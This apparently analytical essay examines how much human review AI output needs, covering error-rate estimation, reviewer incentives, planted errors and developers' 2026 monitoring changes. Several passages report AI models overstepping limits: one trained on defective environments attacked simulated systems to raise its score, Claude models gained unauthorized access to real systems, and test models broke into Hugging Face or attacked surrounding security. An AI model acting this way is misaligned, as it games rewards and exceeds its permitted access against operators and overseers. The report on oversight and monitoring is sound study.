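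This episode illustrates both the volume effect and the value of corrections. To see what harm the flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that it knew to be defective. In tests, that model attacked simulated computer systems to get a high score, and none of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. Because the experiment used a high concentration of known defects, it shows that such flaws can do harm but not how much harm an extra hour of review would prevent.

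### Chains of steps

Much work passes through several steps, and one bad step can spoil all the others. Michael Kremer modeled this in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, and extra workers cannot make up for a botched step. The gain from improving one step is proportional to the quality of all the others, so the steps are complements.

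Suppose a claim needs five steps. The model handles four of them, such as reading the policy and estimating repair costs, and a person inspects the damage. Each step goes right 90 percent of the time, and a claim succeeds only if all five do. Raising the inspection's accuracy from 90 to 99 percent lifts the success rate by 5.9 points, worth $59 a claim at the base value of L. Careful inspection is more valuable with a better model. If the model gets each of its steps right 99 percent of the time, the same improvement in inspection lifts the success rate by 8.6 points, worth $86 a claim.

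The result depends on the person's role. The inspector does a step that the model does not. A reviewer who corrects mistakes in the finished file is in the same position as the reviewer in the original claims office, where fewer errors make review less valuable. An organization that moves its people from checking the model's steps to doing the remaining ones well could be responding sensibly to both effects.

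Organizations also tend to give better models longer jobs. A model that fails at 1 percent of steps gets about 9.6 percent of ten-step jobs wrong, while one that fails at 0.1 percent of steps gets 9.5 percent of hundred-step jobs wrong. The best review time is 7.7 minutes in both cases, assuming a reviewer can check a hundred steps as easily as ten.

Safeguards can combine in the opposite way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection that back one another up. Harm gets through only if every layer fails, so the layers are substitutes, like the model and its reviewer in the claims office. As the model improves, a new safeguard loses value if it backs up the model and gains value if it covers a gap that no other safeguard covers.

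Anthropic spent the spring of 2026 hardening its own computer systems. Claude models then gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, which Anthropic reported on July 30. This happened because internet access had been left open by mistake in an outside partner's test environment. Anthropic says its hardening work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

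### What AI developers added in 2026

Model developers are unusual among organizations that use AI because they run their newest models internally before anyone knows much about them, and an error can harm people far outside the firm. They also published more about their oversight in 2026 than most operators did.

In the largest staffing change on record, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers switched from training to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The surge was temporary, and Anthropic does not say what share of its staff took part. Much of the work protected computer systems and data, and only part of it was oversight in the sense of finding and correcting a model's errors.

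OpenAI's account is mostly about computing and delay. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covers, though the share varies widely between kinds of work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. The figure is a share of monitored work, not of all OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI gives no earlier figure for comparison. Its earlier monitoring focused on internal use and the training runs it considered riskiest, while the new rules cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Because the computing used for monitoring is a share of usage, spending on it will grow as usage does, even if nobody decides to raise it.

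If this system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also call for manual review of training data and an on-call person to answer alerts, though they cover only reinforcement learning.

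Both companies also delayed some of their work. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest run until August 28 and still had some smaller experiments on hold in September. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Constantin had reported on August 19 that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Neither company has put a dollar value on its pauses, though OpenAI speaks of "great cost and delays" to its research.

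In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Capability or the summer's incidents

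By Anthropic's own dates, the effort involving the 150 engineers began in early April, before the summer's incidents that might seem to explain it. In July, OpenAI models under test for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code, and Anthropic's disclosures followed. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* listed the engineers among the changes that came afterwards. Anthropic's explanation cites both capability and volume. The company says its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and its internal use of AI agents had outgrown its existing controls. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which predates the July incidents, already called for rapid and dramatic improvement in security and safeguards.

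OpenAI also has a trigger for more oversight that doesn't depend on an incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards during development, not only at release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level of hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

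The pauses are harder to attribute to capability alone. OpenAI halted some model use in its research systems immediately after the break-in, and its two-week training pause followed within weeks. The company cites both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons. Anthropic's pauses also followed the incidents. A firm that already had the right amount of oversight would not change it after an accident unless the accident taught it something. Both companies learned that their protection had gaps. OpenAI concluded from later tests that its customer safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Anthropic found that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence in its evaluations.

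Both companies were probably already raising their oversight spending before July because their models were becoming more capable and more widely used, and the incidents probably made the increase faster and broader. The two causes are linked, since a weaker model could not have broken into Hugging Face. But these are the companies' own accounts, and both had reason to present their spending as foresight. Without yearly figures for oversight staff and costs, outsiders can't tell how steep the rise was before the summer.

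Astra is the closest example of a better model that gets more oversight. OpenAI gave Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking tasks in a simulated setting and watched for attempts to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned work. Without production safeguards, Sol made such attempts in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Although Astra did better on this measure, OpenAI monitors it more closely. One possible explanation is the higher stakes (see the stakes row of the table), since a single error by a model that can break into well-protected systems could do far more harm. Another is uncertainty about p, because a test without failures does not prove that p is zero.

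OpenAI's stated policy also allows better model behavior to replace some oversight. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave, and it hopes that future models will behave well enough never to set off its monitors. For now, users do some of the extra checking. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before it continues. A customer who adopts the more capable model can therefore have more to check.

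AI developers do not always make firmer commitments as their models become more capable. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios, it withdrew that promise in February 2026, two months before it moved the engineers.

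## How can a firm know that a model is good enough to check less?

So far we have assumed that the claims office knows its model's error rate, p. In practice it has to estimate p, mostly by checking the model's work. A model that does well on its developer's tests may still misread the office's own policies, because the tests use other people's cases. The reviewers' corrections are the office's best evidence about p, so reviewing less also leaves it with less evidence. If the developer then updates the model, a storm changes the mix of claims, or customers start sending photographs instead of descriptions, p can rise without anyone noticing. Complaints reveal only some of these errors, because customers object to a wrong refusal but rarely report an overpayment.

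### How many clean cases it takes

Suppose the office thoroughly checks n randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent, and it is the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the result. It is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

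With the base values, the office should stop reviewing once p falls to 0.2 percent. To show that p is below that level, it needs about 1,500 clean claims, which cost $12,000 to check at eight minutes each. For large claims, where an error costs the office $10,000, the stopping point is 0.02 percent. Showing that p is below that level takes about 15,000 clean claims and $120,000, and few offices receive that many large claims. A firm needs ten times as many claims to demonstrate an error rate one-tenth as high, so the cost of proof rises as models improve and firms trust them with more.

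Good models often fail the test, too. A model with a true error rate of 0.1 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting 1,500 claims in a row right. If the check finds one error, the office needs about 2,400 claims to reach the same conclusion, and if it finds two, the office needs about 3,100.

The number of claims a firm must check depends on the error rate and hardly at all on how many claims it handles. An insurer with a million claims a month can check 1,500 of them for about a cent per claim handled. A firm with 500 claims a month needs three months to collect 1,500, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

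### When reviewers miss errors

The arithmetic above assumes that a check finds every error. Reviewers who spend 3.2 minutes on a claim, the best time for a model with a 1 percent error rate, miss a fifth of the errors. If 10,000 claims contain 100 errors, the office records 80 and estimates p at 0.8 percent. A sample with no recorded errors is also weaker evidence, because the upper bound on p rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. The office then needs a sample of 1,875 claims, instead of 1,500, to support the same bound.

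The bias can reinforce itself. As an illustration, suppose the office handles 10,000 claims a month, the true error rate is 0.5 percent, and the office starts with the right review time, 1.8 minutes. Each month it assumes its reviewers found every error and uses the formula to reset the review time.

| Month | Review time per claim | Errors found | Error rate the office records | Errors that get through |
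|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 min | 30 | 0.30% | 20 |
| 2 | 0.8 min | 17 | 0.17% | 33 |
| 3 | none | 0 | none | 50 |

By the third month the office has stopped reviewing. Its records showed steady improvement, but the model never changed. The office's own loss from missed errors has risen from $2 to $5 a claim, and the total harm, at $3,000 an error, has risen from $6 to $15 a claim. The same thing happens at any true error rate between 0.2 and 0.8 percent, so an office that makes this mistake can stop reviewing when its model's error rate is four times the rate that would justify stopping.

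To correct the estimate, the office has to measure its catch rate. It can have a second person check a random sample of claims without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. Say each reviewer finds 80 errors, and 64 appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 64 of the second's 80, which suggests a catch rate of 80 percent and a total of 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 errors in the sample. If the second reviewer could see the first one's decisions, the lists would overlap more and the estimated catch rate would be too high.

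Comparing two people's lists of errors works only if they miss different ones. If neither can see 20 of the 100 errors and both find the other 80, their lists match perfectly and the office concludes that it catches everything. Planted-error tests avoid this problem only if the planted errors resemble the model's real ones. For a few cases, the office may need a different kind of check, such as sending someone to look at the roof.

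### Supervisors who never find out

A supervisor can work conscientiously for years without learning whether a machine is better than they are, as de Véricourt and Gurkan showed in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023). In their model, a doctor gets a machine's recommendation on each case and decides whether to act, for example by ordering a biopsy. The doctor starts with some belief about whether the machine is better or worse and updates it correctly on the evidence. But the doctor learns whether the machine was right only after acting, because nobody sees the result of a biopsy that wasn't done. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

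When few cases need action, a doctor whose machine is better than she is never settles on whether to trust it. While she trusts it, she verifies only the cases it flags, so she sees its false alarms but not the many cases where it rightly advised her to do nothing. Her trust falls until she goes back to her own judgement. The cases she then acts on show her how good the machine's advice was, so her trust recovers and the cycle repeats. When many cases need action, the danger is a machine that is worse than she is. Most of its flags are correct and the patients it missed never come to light, so she may end up trusting it for good. The proofs by de Véricourt and Gurkan also imply a middle range in which she eventually learns whether the machine is better or worse than she is.

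More cases of the same sort don't help the doctor, because the problem is which cases she verifies. A random sample that included cases where nobody acted would remove the bias. Checking those cases is hard to justify when it means operating on people who seem healthy, but a claims office can reopen a paid claim for a few dollars. The doctor's task is also easier in the model than it would be in practice, because she knows how accurate a better and a worse machine would each be, and the machine never changes.

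Learning from incidents can distort judgement in the opposite direction, by making a model look worse than it is. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) gives an invented example of cancer screening in which a clinic discovers 80 percent of the cases where AI led it to miss a cancer, but only 1 percent of the cases where AI led it to find one. Using the AI raises the value of the clinic's decisions from 0.18 to 0.40 on the paper's scale, but the clinic's own payoff drops to 0.15 once it counts the blame for the misses it discovers. A firm that judges its model by incident reviews could keep too much checking or drop a good model. Lehner and Yeo also expect experts to overrate how often they would have got a case right unaided. They recommend measuring the AI and unaided people on the same cases, and having the AI-assisted readings done by different people from those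 who read unaided.

### What overestimating the model costs

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, ask what happens when workers act on a wrong belief about p. A worker with a fixed number of hours sets up each project, lets an AI attempt it, and then reviews the result. As in the claims office, each additional minute of review repairs fewer failures. More review per project also leaves time for fewer projects, so the worker chooses the review time that yields the most successful ones.

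When a worker has accurate beliefs about an AI's quality, a better AI always helps: the worker reviews less, attempts more projects and completes more of them successfully. A worker who overestimates the AI reviews too little, and if the overestimate is large enough, a better AI can reduce the number of successful projects. The table applies Qi and Wang's formulas to illustrative numbers. In this example, setting up a project takes four hours, an hour of review repairs 63 percent of failures, and the overconfident worker overestimates every AI to the same degree, as Qi and Wang define it.

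| AI's true failure rate | Rate the overconfident worker believes | Successes per 1,000 hours, accurate belief | Successes per 1,000 hours, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 144 | 144 |
| 80% | 60% | 150 | 148 |
| 50% | 20% | 163 | 125 |
| 20% | 2% | 200 | 200 |

In the third row the overconfident worker stops reviewing, attempts 250 projects and fails at half of them, which is worse than working without AI. The loss disappears in the last row because even a well-informed worker would not review there. Overconfidence therefore does harm when the AI is good enough that the worker stops reviewing but not yet good enough to justify stopping. A worker who underestimates the AI reviews too much and gains less from each improvement, but is never worse off because of one.

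Failure rates this high seem odd compared with the claims office because a failed project in this model wastes only the time spent on it. If failures also did damage, as a wrong letter does, more review would be worthwhile and cutting it by mistake would do more harm. The paper does not measure how far real workers misjudge their tools, but it explains why misjudgement might last: performance varies between tasks, new models arrive within months, and verification bias hides part of the record.

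Qi and Wang compare two remedies. The firm can charge workers for part of the cost of the AI, which makes each extra project more expensive and encourages more review per project. This works well while the AI is cheap, but workers stop using an expensive AI if they must pay too much of its cost. Alternatively, the firm can correct workers' beliefs about the AI through training, published failure rates and tests on its own tasks. When workers overestimate the AI, correction always raises profit in the model. When they are mildly sceptical, it can lower profit, because the firm pays for every AI attempt and so prefers more review per project than workers would choose. Measurement is therefore the safer remedy when the firm is worried about overconfidence, though it must still pay for a large enough sample.

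### Testing the model and its reviewers together

A firm can have people check only the cases on which the model is unsure, and then test whether the model and reviewers together are reliable enough. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for this, called READY, and try it on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Each system gives an answer and states how confident it is. A human reviews the answers below a confidence threshold, and the rest go through unchecked.

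The researchers use half of the cases to choose the threshold that meets a reliability target with the least review. They then apply it unchanged to the other 375 cases. The arrangement qualifies only if the lower 95 percent bound on its reliability is above the target. Because some thresholds look good by luck, the researchers aim five points above the target when choosing. Across the targets they tried, 95 percent of arrangements qualified with this margin, compared with 46 percent without it.

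Two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own needed quite different amounts of review. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8 percent of the first half right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5 percent. To qualify at a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 percent of cases to people and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent, because its stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. How much checking a firm can cut therefore depends on both the model's accuracy and whether its errors fall among the cases that people will see. Another system, GLM-5.2, reached an estimated 76.2 percent with 10.9 percent review but still failed because its lower bound was 72.5 percent.

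The weak point is that Chatrath and colleagues assume people get 90 percent of the referred cases right, although nobody reviewed those cases. They report that the arrangement with Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers got only 68 percent right, but the one with GPT-5.6-Luna would need 89 percent. Reviewers see the cases that were hard for the model, so 90 percent may be optimistic. The 76 percent target is also far from what the claims office needs. Even if all 375 test cases had come out right, the test could only have shown that the error rate was below 0.8 percent.

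READY's rules for keeping a result valid also apply to other firms. If an arrangement fails, the firm cannot adjust its threshold and retest it on the same cases. Related cases count together, so 1,500 claims from one storm are much weaker evidence than 1,500 from a normal year. If the model, its tools or the mix of cases changes materially, the firm has to run the test again from the start.

### Reversing a cut

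After the test, the office can keep tracking the error rate at low cost. Suppose it stops full review at an error rate of 0.2 percent but still has someone check 500 random claims a month for eight minutes each, at a cost of 40 cents per claim handled. It resumes full review if the sample contains four or more errors. If the error rate jumps to 1 percent, there is about a 74 percent chance that the first month's sample will trigger full review. If the rate stays at 0.2 percent, the sample will trigger full review unnecessarily about once in four years. Outside researchers would also want a record like the log of sampled claims.

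An alarm helps only if the office still has people who can review. Suppose the office now spends 3.2 minutes reviewing each claim, and a new model's error rate is either 0.1 or 1 percent. Stopping review saves $2.42 a claim if the rate is 0.1 percent and costs an extra $4.78 a claim if it is 1 percent. Waiting a month costs at most $24,200 in lost savings. In that month, 1,500 thorough checks would turn up one or two errors at the lower rate or about 15 at the higher rate. If the office instead stops review at once, the mistake costs about $143,000 if the error rate is 1 percent and rehiring takes three months.

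Rehired reviewers may also have lost skill, as in Gan and Gan's model. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes, with support from a simulation, that people who can rely on an assistant to always be right may check less and so learn less about judging for themselves. The people left after a long run with an excellent model might then be poor at noticing when it gets worse.

Commentators most often cite the case of Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 it announced that its AI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service employees with comparable customer satisfaction, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had weighed too heavily in the decision and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

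Klarna's reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested. Ivanova's *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (2025) reported that the pilot had two new freelance agents, and that Klarna was otherwise still not replacing employees who left. A spokesperson called the company "very much still AI-first". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that Klarna was still outsourcing work to a few thousand human agents, which probably made the reversal easier.

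Klarna's case is at best indirect evidence about oversight, because its human agents answered customers and did not review the chatbot's answers. Klarna also published no quality figures that would show what went wrong. Its satisfaction scores looked fine in 2024, so either they did not measure something that mattered to the chief executive or quality fell later.

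## Do reviewers stay attentive when errors become rare?

The calculations so far assume that reviewers are attentive for every minute of review the claims office pays for. But the office can see only how long a reviewer keeps a file open, not how closely they read it. Close reading is tiring, and the office bears the cost of missed errors, so reviewers have less reason to take care. Economists call this moral hazard. The catch rate therefore depends on what reviewers gain by catching errors, and that gain shrinks as errors become rare. A reviewer who approves 100 files unread from a model with a 10 percent error rate lets about ten errors through, and somebody will probably notice. If the error rate is 0.1 percent, there is about a 90 percent chance that the reviewer lets no errors through.

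### What attention costs when pay depends on accuracy

An office could pay its reviewers for getting claims right. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show why this becomes expensive. In their simplest case, the reviewer chooses a catch rate, e, at a cost in effort of e²/2. If we measure that cost in dollars, catching half of the errors costs the reviewer 12.5 cents a claim and catching all of them costs 50 cents. The office pays a reward R for each claim that goes out right, which happens if the model was right or the reviewer caught its error. The reviewer's expected pay, less the cost of effort, is

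R × (1 − p + pe) − e²/2

Suppose a fraction p of items contain errors, and a reviewer who catches a share e of those errors earns a bonus R for each one. Raising e slightly increases expected pay at a rate of pR and the burden of effort at a rate of e, so the reviewer stops at e = pR. An office that wants its reviewers to catch half of the errors must therefore set R = 0.5/p, which rises as errors become rarer. The dollar amounts are illustrative.

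| p | Reward per correct claim | Expected pay per claim | What the reviewer would earn without reading anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $4.50 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $49.50 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $499.50 |

In every row, reading carefully adds 25 cents to the reviewer's expected pay. The rest of that pay rewards the reviewer for the model's work, and it grows tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a similar effect when people and AI do different parts of an investment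 project. Better AI makes the project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm must pay the worker more.

Yin and colleagues prove that the pattern does not depend on the effort cost used in the example. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct cases, and effort has rising costs and diminishing returns, the expected pay needed to keep effort above any given level is at least a constant divided by p. Checking only a random sample doesn't reduce expected pay, because an office that checks one claim in ten has to offer ten times the reward on each claim it checks.

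They also prove a weaker result for every scheme in which pay depends only on which final answers were right, including bonuses for a whole batch and payments for agreeing with a second reviewer. The necessary pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero. But for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, their lower bound on that pay grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so it triples when p falls from 10 to 0.1 percent, while 1/p rises a hundredfold.

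The weaker result leaves room for cheaper schemes, and their cost depends heavily on the number of claims in a batch. Suppose p is 1 percent and the office pays $82 only when all 100 claims in a batch are right. A reviewer who catches half of the errors has a 61 percent chance of the bonus, compared with 37 percent for one who reads nothing, and catching half is the reviewer's best choice. The expected payment is again about $50, but it now covers 100 claims instead of one. If the batch grows as errors become rarer, the cost per claim stays at about 50 cents. It grows without limit when the batch size is fixed. The scheme also has drawbacks. A reviewer who knows that one error has slipped through has no reason to read the remaining files, and the office has to find out whether all 100 claims were right.

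Both theorems also assume that pay can't be negative. If the office could fine the reviewer $50 for each missed error, then at p = 1 percent the reviewer would again catch half of the errors, and the expected fine would be only 25 cents a claim. At p = 0.1 percent the fine would have to be $500. Few reviewers would accept that for missing one error among claims that were nearly all correct. The threat of dismissal is also a kind of fine, but it works only if the office discovers the errors its reviewers miss.

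### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a way to pay for attention that does not depend on the model's error rate. In a small, random share of cases, which they call sentinel tasks, the office replaces the model's answer with a wrong one and pays the reviewer a bonus for correcting it. The reviewer knows how often the office plants errors and how large the bonus is, but can't tell which cases are planted and so chooses one level of care for all of them.

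If the office plants errors in 5 percent of cases and pays a bonus b for each one the reviewer corrects, the catch rate that is best for the reviewer is 0.05 × b. A $10 bonus therefore leads the reviewer to catch half of all errors, planted and real, whatever the value of p. The expected bonus is 25 cents a claim, compared with $499.75 under accuracy pay at p = 0.1 percent. At that error rate, catching half of the real errors saves the office 50 cents a claim, so the bonus is worth paying until p falls below 0.05 percent.

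The planted errors must look like the model's own. If reviewers can recognize them, for example because the policy number is always wrong, they can collect every bonus while ignoring everything else, and the office will record a high catch rate. Realistic errors also become harder to make as the model improves, because a model that errs on 0.1 percent of 10,000 monthly claims gives the office only ten examples a month to copy. Yin and colleagues also assume that reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one. A reviewer who rejects every proposal would catch every planted error, so the office also has to score reviewers on the claims that the model got right.

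The planted errors must never reach customers. With 10,000 claims a month, a 5 percent rate means 500 planted errors, and reviewers who catch half of them approve the other 250. At p = 0.1 percent, those reviewers miss only five real errors. If the system that holds back planted claims failed for one in 50 of the approved ones, it would send out five more wrong letters and double the total. The office must also know the right answer for each planted claim in advance. Closed files would work if reviewers don't remember them. A firm that can't alter the model's output can add cases that the model is known to get wrong, but Yin and colleagues warn that this may distort the mix of cases.

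The study used simulated reviewers, who responded to bonuses exactly as the formula predicts. It applied the scheme to estimating public opinion from a survey and a property of proteins from laboratory data. Planted errors, combined with a method for choosing which cases to send to people, cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80 percent on the survey and 70 percent on the proteins. These savings assume that people would behave the same way. The study doesn't show whether a $10 bonus would keep real claims reviewers alert for a year, which may depend on how they feel about an employer that plants errors to catch them.

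### Choosing a less reliable model

A better model may raise total costs for an office that pays reviewers for accuracy and can't plant errors. Suppose each missed error still costs the office $1,000, the effort cost is the same as before, and the office chooses the reward that minimizes its total cost.

| p | Best reward per correct claim | Share of errors caught | Pay per claim | Loss from missed errors | Office's total cost |
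|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | 100% | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| 5% | $20 | 100% | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| 3% | none | 0% | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| 1% | none | 0% | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| 0.1% | none | 0% | $0 | $1 | $1 |

Once the model's error rate falls to about 3.1 percent, the office stops paying for attention. It would rather keep the 10 percent model than move to a 5 or 3 percent one, and a 1 percent model costs it the same as the 10 percent one. The 1 percent model is much worse for customers, because 100 wrong letters in every 10,000 go out instead of none. The example makes the 10 percent model look better than it is by assuming that a reviewer who tries hard enough catches every error. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online publication, Bastani and Cachon say a rational firm may put off adopting better AI, rely on it completely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less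 reliable system that keeps people engaged. The example still explains these choices. If the office could use planted errors instead, its bonuses and losses together would never exceed $1 a claim, and it would have no reason to prefer a worse model.

The idea of deliberately choosing a weaker AI predates the contracting paradox. In 2020, Susan Athey of Stanford and Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto studied how a firm should divide authority between a person and an AI. If the firm needs the person's effort, it may do better with an AI that is less reliable than the best available. *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, an account of the work from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gives the examples of drivers who get lazy about checking their mirrors and personnel managers who put less effort into finding outstanding candidates.

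A firm can often get the same benefit without accepting more errors. Bastani and Cachon's work also supports choosing models that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over models that are equally reliable at everything. Suppose two models each make 100 errors in 10,000 claims. The first spreads them evenly, and accuracy pay that gets reviewers to catch half of them costs $497,500 a month. The second makes all of its errors on 1,000 water-damage claims, so reviewers know where to look. The office offers accuracy pay only on those claims, where the error rate is 10 percent, and the bill is $4,750.

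### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School studied whether people relax when an AI is better. His paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* begins with a model of a recruiter who gets an AI's signal about each candidate. The recruiter can follow the signal, or put in effort and be certain of making the right decision. If a correct decision is worth ten times as much to the recruiter as avoiding that effort, the recruiter studies only candidates on whom the AI has at least a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The table applies Dell'Acqua's formulas to a pool in which half of the candidates are suitable.

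| How often the AI alone is wrong | Candidates the recruiter leaves to the AI | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 12.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 3.1% | 90% | 0.7% |

In Dell'Acqua's model, cutting the AI's error rate from 25 to 12.5 percent leads to more wrong decisions, because the recruiter now accepts small risks on three times as many candidates. A further improvement reduces the number of wrong decisions again. Decisions are perfect with a useless AI only because the model assumes that effort always gives the right answer. The recruiter benefits from every improvement, since the effort saved outweighs any extra mistakes. In a related model from *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), workers' effort falls abruptly once the AI passes a certain level of reliability, and output falls with it.

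To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so he knew which candidates were good enough. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, one that was right about 75 percent of the time, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters judged the first four applications on their own and the next eight with their AI, learning after each one whether they had been right. They got no feedback on the last 32. They earned their usual rate for the hour, $40.25 on average, and up to $20 more for accuracy.

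Recruiters with either imperfect AI were more accurate on average than those without one. Those with the 75-percent AI did better than those with the 85-percent AI, spent more time on each application, and were less likely to follow the advice. Recruiters with the perfect AI did best, although they did not always follow it. If the bonus rose evenly with accuracy over the last 32 applications, correcting an AI error was worth about 60 cents. A recruiter who caught every error would have earned at most 16 cents more per application with the 75-percent AI, and 9 cents more with the 85-percent one. Recruiters with the 85-percent AI therefore had less to gain from staying attentive, which may explain part of the difference in effort, as in Yin and colleagues' model.

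The gap in accuracy is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Dell'Acqua measured accuracy both by whether each decision was right and by a ten-point score that also rewarded recruiters for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. The difference between the 75-percent and 85-percent groups was statistically significant on the ten-point score but less precisely estimated for right and wrong decisions, so it may partly reflect how sure the recruiters felt. It is also based on only 81 people, after Dell'Acqua excluded 19 who failed an attention check, though he reports similar results with them included.

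Inattention may not explain the whole gap either. A recruiter who always followed the 85-percent AI would have been right 85 percent of the time. To do better with the 75-percent AI, a recruiter would have had to correct more than two in five of its errors without rejecting any good advice. That is a lot to expect, because the mathematics scores were not obvious from the résumés, as Collins points out in *Human-AI collaboration*. So some recruiters with the better AI probably overrode it when it was right. Experienced recruiters, whom Dell'Acqua describes as more inclined to think for themselves, did worse than inexperienced ones with both the 85-percent and the perfect AI. Rejecting a perfect AI's advice is a sign of overconfidence rather than inattention.

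The effort data do not fully match the model, which predicts that people with no useful AI work hardest. Recruiters with the 75-percent AI spent more time on each application than those with no AI. Perhaps an AI that makes visible mistakes prompts people to question its advice. Dell'Acqua also says that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it better, but the accuracy gaps between the groups hardly changed from the first half of the 32 applications to the second.

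For a claims office, the largest gap in this evidence is that errors were common. Dell'Acqua's better AI was wrong on 15 percent of applications, and his recruiters worked for about an hour. His experiment supports the claim that people check less when they believe an AI is better, but it did not test reviewers who have been reading claims for six months and see one error in 1,000.

### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

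A second experiment also found that people try less when AI gives them more to rely on, but the better advice outweighed the lost effort. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people on the research platform Prolific to judge whether statements were true or false. For each statement, participants saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, then gave their own estimate. The researchers recorded how long each participant took, clicks on the search link, and whether participants said they had used an outside source.

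The researchers wanted to find the best division of labour without testing every possible one, so they first measured how often people were right at each level of AI confidence. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, it's right 95 percent of the time when it's 95 percent sure. If people who see that figure are right only 90 percent of the time, the firm should let the AI decide. If people who see a figure of 60 percent are right 70 percent of the time, the firm should send the case to a person. (These percentages are invented.) A rational reviewer would never do worse than the AI's figure, because they could do as well by following the AI.

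Participants did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to people trusting their own information too much, not to distrust of the AI. They concluded that the best policy was to automate the confident cases and send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's probability. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own information. Showing them a more precise probability still helped, so there was no reason to hide it or choose a vaguer AI, though either could be justified under Athey and colleagues' theory.

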